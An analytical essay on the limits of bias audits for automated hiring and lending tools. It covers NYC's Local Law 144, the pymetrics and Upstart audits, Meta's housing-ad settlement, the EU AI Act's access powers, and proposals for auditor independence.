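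In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years that revealed one reason for the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. To complain, an applicant would also have had to know that a tool had assessed her and that the law covered it.

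The department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. The audits were on public websites, so finding these problems did not require confidential data.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it has since gained a more combative commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes his first ten months in office. He has more money and staff than his predecessors and a new division for research and data analysis. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions.

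The law has hardly changed. *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would create an office of AI oversight within the department, but its complaints process is for breaches of consumer protection law. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* only orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees.

Other states have not copied New York's audit either. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, say that Connecticut's new law borrows from New York's but replaces the audit with a written notice, which employers must give from October 2027. The notice must name the tool and the sources of the applicant's personal data that it analyses, but not the sources of the data that trained the model. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and requires them to tell employees about their use of AI, but has postponed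 the detailed rules.

### The pymetrics audit

An auditor with access to a vendor's code can examine things that Local Law 144 does not cover. In 2020 pymetrics, a company that assessed job candidates with computer games, hired Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, to audit its software. Wilson's team spent three months on the audit, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

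The company said that it tested each new model against the four-fifths guideline before a client used it, and retrained any model that failed until it passed. Wilson's page *Algorithm Audits* explains that the main question was whether the source code did this, and the team concluded that it did. A customer couldn't have learned this from impact ratios, because a tool with no safeguard in its code can produce acceptable ratios for a year by luck.

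But a company that keeps retraining until a model passes can also be lucky. Suppose every model it trains has a true ratio of 0.75, and the test measures this with a standard error of 0.05. Each model then has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 0.80. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten models passes is

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 83%

Code that works exactly as the company describes could therefore release a model that does not meet the guideline. An auditor needs new outcome data from real applicants to rule this out.

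Critics of such audits object that the developer decides in advance what question the audit will answer. Wilson's team checked a claim that pymetrics had made about itself. Confirming that claim does not show that the games measure anything an employer should care about, because a tool that picked candidates at random would also satisfy the four-fifths guideline.

The other criticism concerns independence. Pymetrics hired the auditors, and four of its employees then helped write the academic paper about the audit. That paper, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, has eight authors in total. It also describes how pymetrics approached fairness, so there was a reason to involve the company's staff, and the university researchers wrote the separate audit report alone. Still, a reader checking whether a company is telling the truth will reasonably give less weight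 to a paper the company helped write. These ties don't show that the audit reached the wrong answer. It deserves credit for a narrow, checkable finding, but it would have been more convincing if someone other than pymetrics had chosen the question.

### The Upstart monitorship

The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending model, was appointed more independently and had a harder question to answer. The two advocacy groups behind the monitorship, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, worried that Upstart's use of borrowers' education data might disadvantage communities of color. The firm worked with the analytics company Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin. Its interim report describes the main task as finding out whether less discriminatory alternatives could maintain the model's accuracy.

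To answer that, the monitor had to compare Upstart's model with alternatives that Upstart had never used. Approval rates alone can't show how well an untried model would predict defaults. The monitor needed loan records and a way to run other models on them, so it depended on confidential cooperation from Upstart, and the public saw its four reports but not the records.

By November 2021, the monitor had found no significant differences in the prices offered to any protected group, but it had found a statistically significant gap in approvals between black and non-Hispanic white applicants (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2021). The monitor, Relman Colfax (2024), reported finding no quantitative evidence that any variable in the model acted as a close proxy for a protected trait. An investigator who looked only for a suspicious variable would have cleared the model despite the approval gap.

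The monitor then looked for a fairer model and in September 2022 reported one that would probably have been viable. But according to Relman Colfax's overview, Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same search to its current model and future updates instead of adopting the alternative. Any slow, thorough audit has this problem, and a company could exploit it by releasing a new version whenever an auditor is close to a finding. Lenders update their models for many reasons, and nothing suggests that Upstart did so to avoid the audit.

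The final disagreement was about accuracy. In its last report, Relman Colfax stresses that nobody knows exactly how well any model will perform, so a small measured difference between two models may mean little. Suppose the existing model ranks borrowers correctly in 70.0% of comparisons and the alternative in 69.7%, but each figure could easily be off by half a point. The monitor would consider that uncertainty when deciding whether the two models were comparable. A lender with billions of dollars in loans might reply that the alternative is still less accurate by its best estimate, and that even a drop of 0.3 points would lose it a lot of money across that many loans.

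Upstart offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate the company's claims about it. This led to an impasse, according to the joint announcement on Upstart's website. The company did adopt nearly all the other recommendations, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

Upstart explained itself to an informed monitor, whose judgement the public could read. But no one could settle the dispute, because the parties had made their agreement outside court and the monitor could only make recommendations.

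### Meta's housing advertisements

A court oversaw the settlement that Meta, the owner of Facebook, reached with the US Justice Department in June 2022. The department had accused Meta of using algorithms that relied partly on race, sex and other protected traits to decide which users saw housing advertisements. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and to stop offering a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also promised to build a system to reduce the disparities in who saw housing advertisements.

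The system compares the people who see an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. If half of the eligible users are women but women receive 62% of the views, the system adjusts delivery to reduce the 12-percentage-point difference. Meta doesn't ask its American users for their race, so the system estimates the racial makeup of groups from surnames and locations, and adds noise to protect users' privacy.

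In January 2023, Meta and the department agreed on numerical targets. By the end of that year, the difference had to be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and no more than 10% for estimated race and ethnicity in 81.0% of them. An outside consultancy, Guidehouse, would verify the results. Meta had to give Guidehouse whatever information it needed to do so, and the court would resolve any dispute about what Meta had to disclose.

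This arrangement avoids much of what went wrong with Upstart. The parties agreed on the acceptable disparity in advance, so they couldn't reach an impasse over it later. The targets apply to results, so they still apply however often Meta changes its model. Neither the public nor, for this purpose, the reviewer needs to know what data the delivery model was trained on. Meta had to answer to a body that could judge it and impose consequences, which comes close to Bovens's definition of accountability. The case therefore refutes the claim that the public must be able to see the training data. However, federal investigators had examined Meta before it settled, so people outside the company may have learned something about that data.

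The targets have limits too. They compare the users who see an advertisement with those eligible to see it, so if an advertiser chooses a mostly white audience, the system can meet its target by showing the advertisement to mostly white people. Errors in the estimates of race could also make the results look better than they are. The settlement provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026, whereas a law could have made the duty permanent.

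### What European authorities may see

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives national authorities access to the datasets behind high-risk systems, which is more than Guidehouse needed. If necessary, they can access the developer's computers remotely. But they can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. An official who suspected the invented vendor could therefore count the applicants over fifty, or retrain the model without one client's records if the vendor supplied the means, before reading the source code.

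Under Article 77, national equality bodies have to get documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't show whether discrimination occurred, an equality body can ask that authority to organise tests of the system. Article 77 arguably gives equality bodies no right of their own to the data, because Article 74 mentions datasets separately from documentation. Equality bodies, which specialise in discrimination, would then depend on a product safety regulator that may know little about discrimination law to examine the data.

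A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can order the developer to correct a system that endangers people's rights, or take it off the market. She might therefore benefit without seeing the dataset. Neither Wilson's team nor Upstart's monitor had the power to impose consequences.

Authorities have little to enforce with Article 74 until the postponed duties take effect. By early December 2026, no authority had announced that it had used Article 74 or 77 to examine a system for discrimination. Article 74 also gives authorities no right to the data behind older systems covered by the exemption for products already on the market.

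Since 2018, European data protection authorities have been able to demand access to any personal data they need for an investigation, which can include training data. In December 2021, the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. One of the violations was the use of nationality as an indicator in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky. Because nationality was an input to the system, the regulator could find its use unlawful without tracing how the system had learned to treat foreigners. The authority investigated in confidence and published its conclusions, so the public did not need to see the claimants' files.

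### Audits of frontier models

Some American states have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, but those laws cover catastrophic risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act targets comparable harms.

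A model that unfairly rejects a million job applicants would not meet that definition. An evaluator working under such a law may get excellent access to a company's models but would have no reason to calculate an impact ratio. Legislators could have evaluators check for discrimination during the same visits, but they would have to write that into the law.

### False assurance

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit, because an employer with a certificate may stop wondering whether its hiring tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version didn't say how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which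 that auditor had failed a tool.

Despite the force of this argument, Local Law 144 was better than nothing. Without it, Gerchick and colleagues would have had no audits to criticise, and the public would not know that about half of those audits contain a ratio below the guideline. The law's worst feature is that it lets employers decide whether they have to disclose evidence against themselves. A city could require every employer that uses such a tool to file with the regulator either its audit or a written declaration of why the law doesn't apply. A false declaration would be much easier to punish than a missing web page. Gerchick and colleagues also want the regulator to publish all the audits in one place and employers to keep old ones available, since some had replaced an earlier audit with a new one at the same web address.

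Auditors also need common standards. HR Brew found that three vendors used the word "audit" for different things: a review of engineering processes, a consultancy's assessment of bias, and regular checks of a chatbot's vocabulary. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* acknowledges that there are no generally accepted standards. The auditor gives an opinion on the company's own assertions, and the company is responsible for ensuring that the documents it submits contain no misrepresentations. Financial auditors work similarly, but they have detailed rules about what to check and are inspected themselves. Local Law 144, by contrast, largely lets auditors decide how to get access, what further evidence to collect and, as Cen and Alur note, how to interpret it.

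Standards won't help much if an auditor loses business by applying them. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. For a random half of the factories in their experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories responded by polluting less.

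A city could do the same with hiring tools. Employers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign the auditors, and a second auditor would recalculate a sample of the results. Repeating a bias audit is a little harder than repeating a chimney measurement, because the second auditor needs the applicants' records. She would have to see them in confidence, but they are outcome data, which the employer already holds. The Comptroller's review of the 32 audits suggests that even checking the published summaries would uncover many problems.

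Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* gives a reason to regulate vendors directly. Thorough work on fairness takes skilled people away from building features that sell, and collecting more representative data costs extra. Without oversight or the threat of a lawsuit, a vendor that does this work may lose business to one that doesn't. An audit law that applies only to employers does little to change vendors' incentives.

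Local Law 144 requires nothing after a bad result, and Upstart was free to reject the recommendation that mattered most. A stricter law could give the employer and the vendor, say, 60 days after a low ratio in an adequate sample to justify the tool, change it or stop using it. The vendor could try to justify the tool with evidence that its scores predict good work. If that failed and the vendor said that no fairer version was possible, the regulator would have a specific reason to ask for the training data and could have an expert test the claim in confidence. The Act's rule on source code similarly makes more sensitive material available only when the rest has not settled the question. Most audits would never get that far, but a vendor that knew the regulator could ask for the data would have less to gain from a vague answer at the start.
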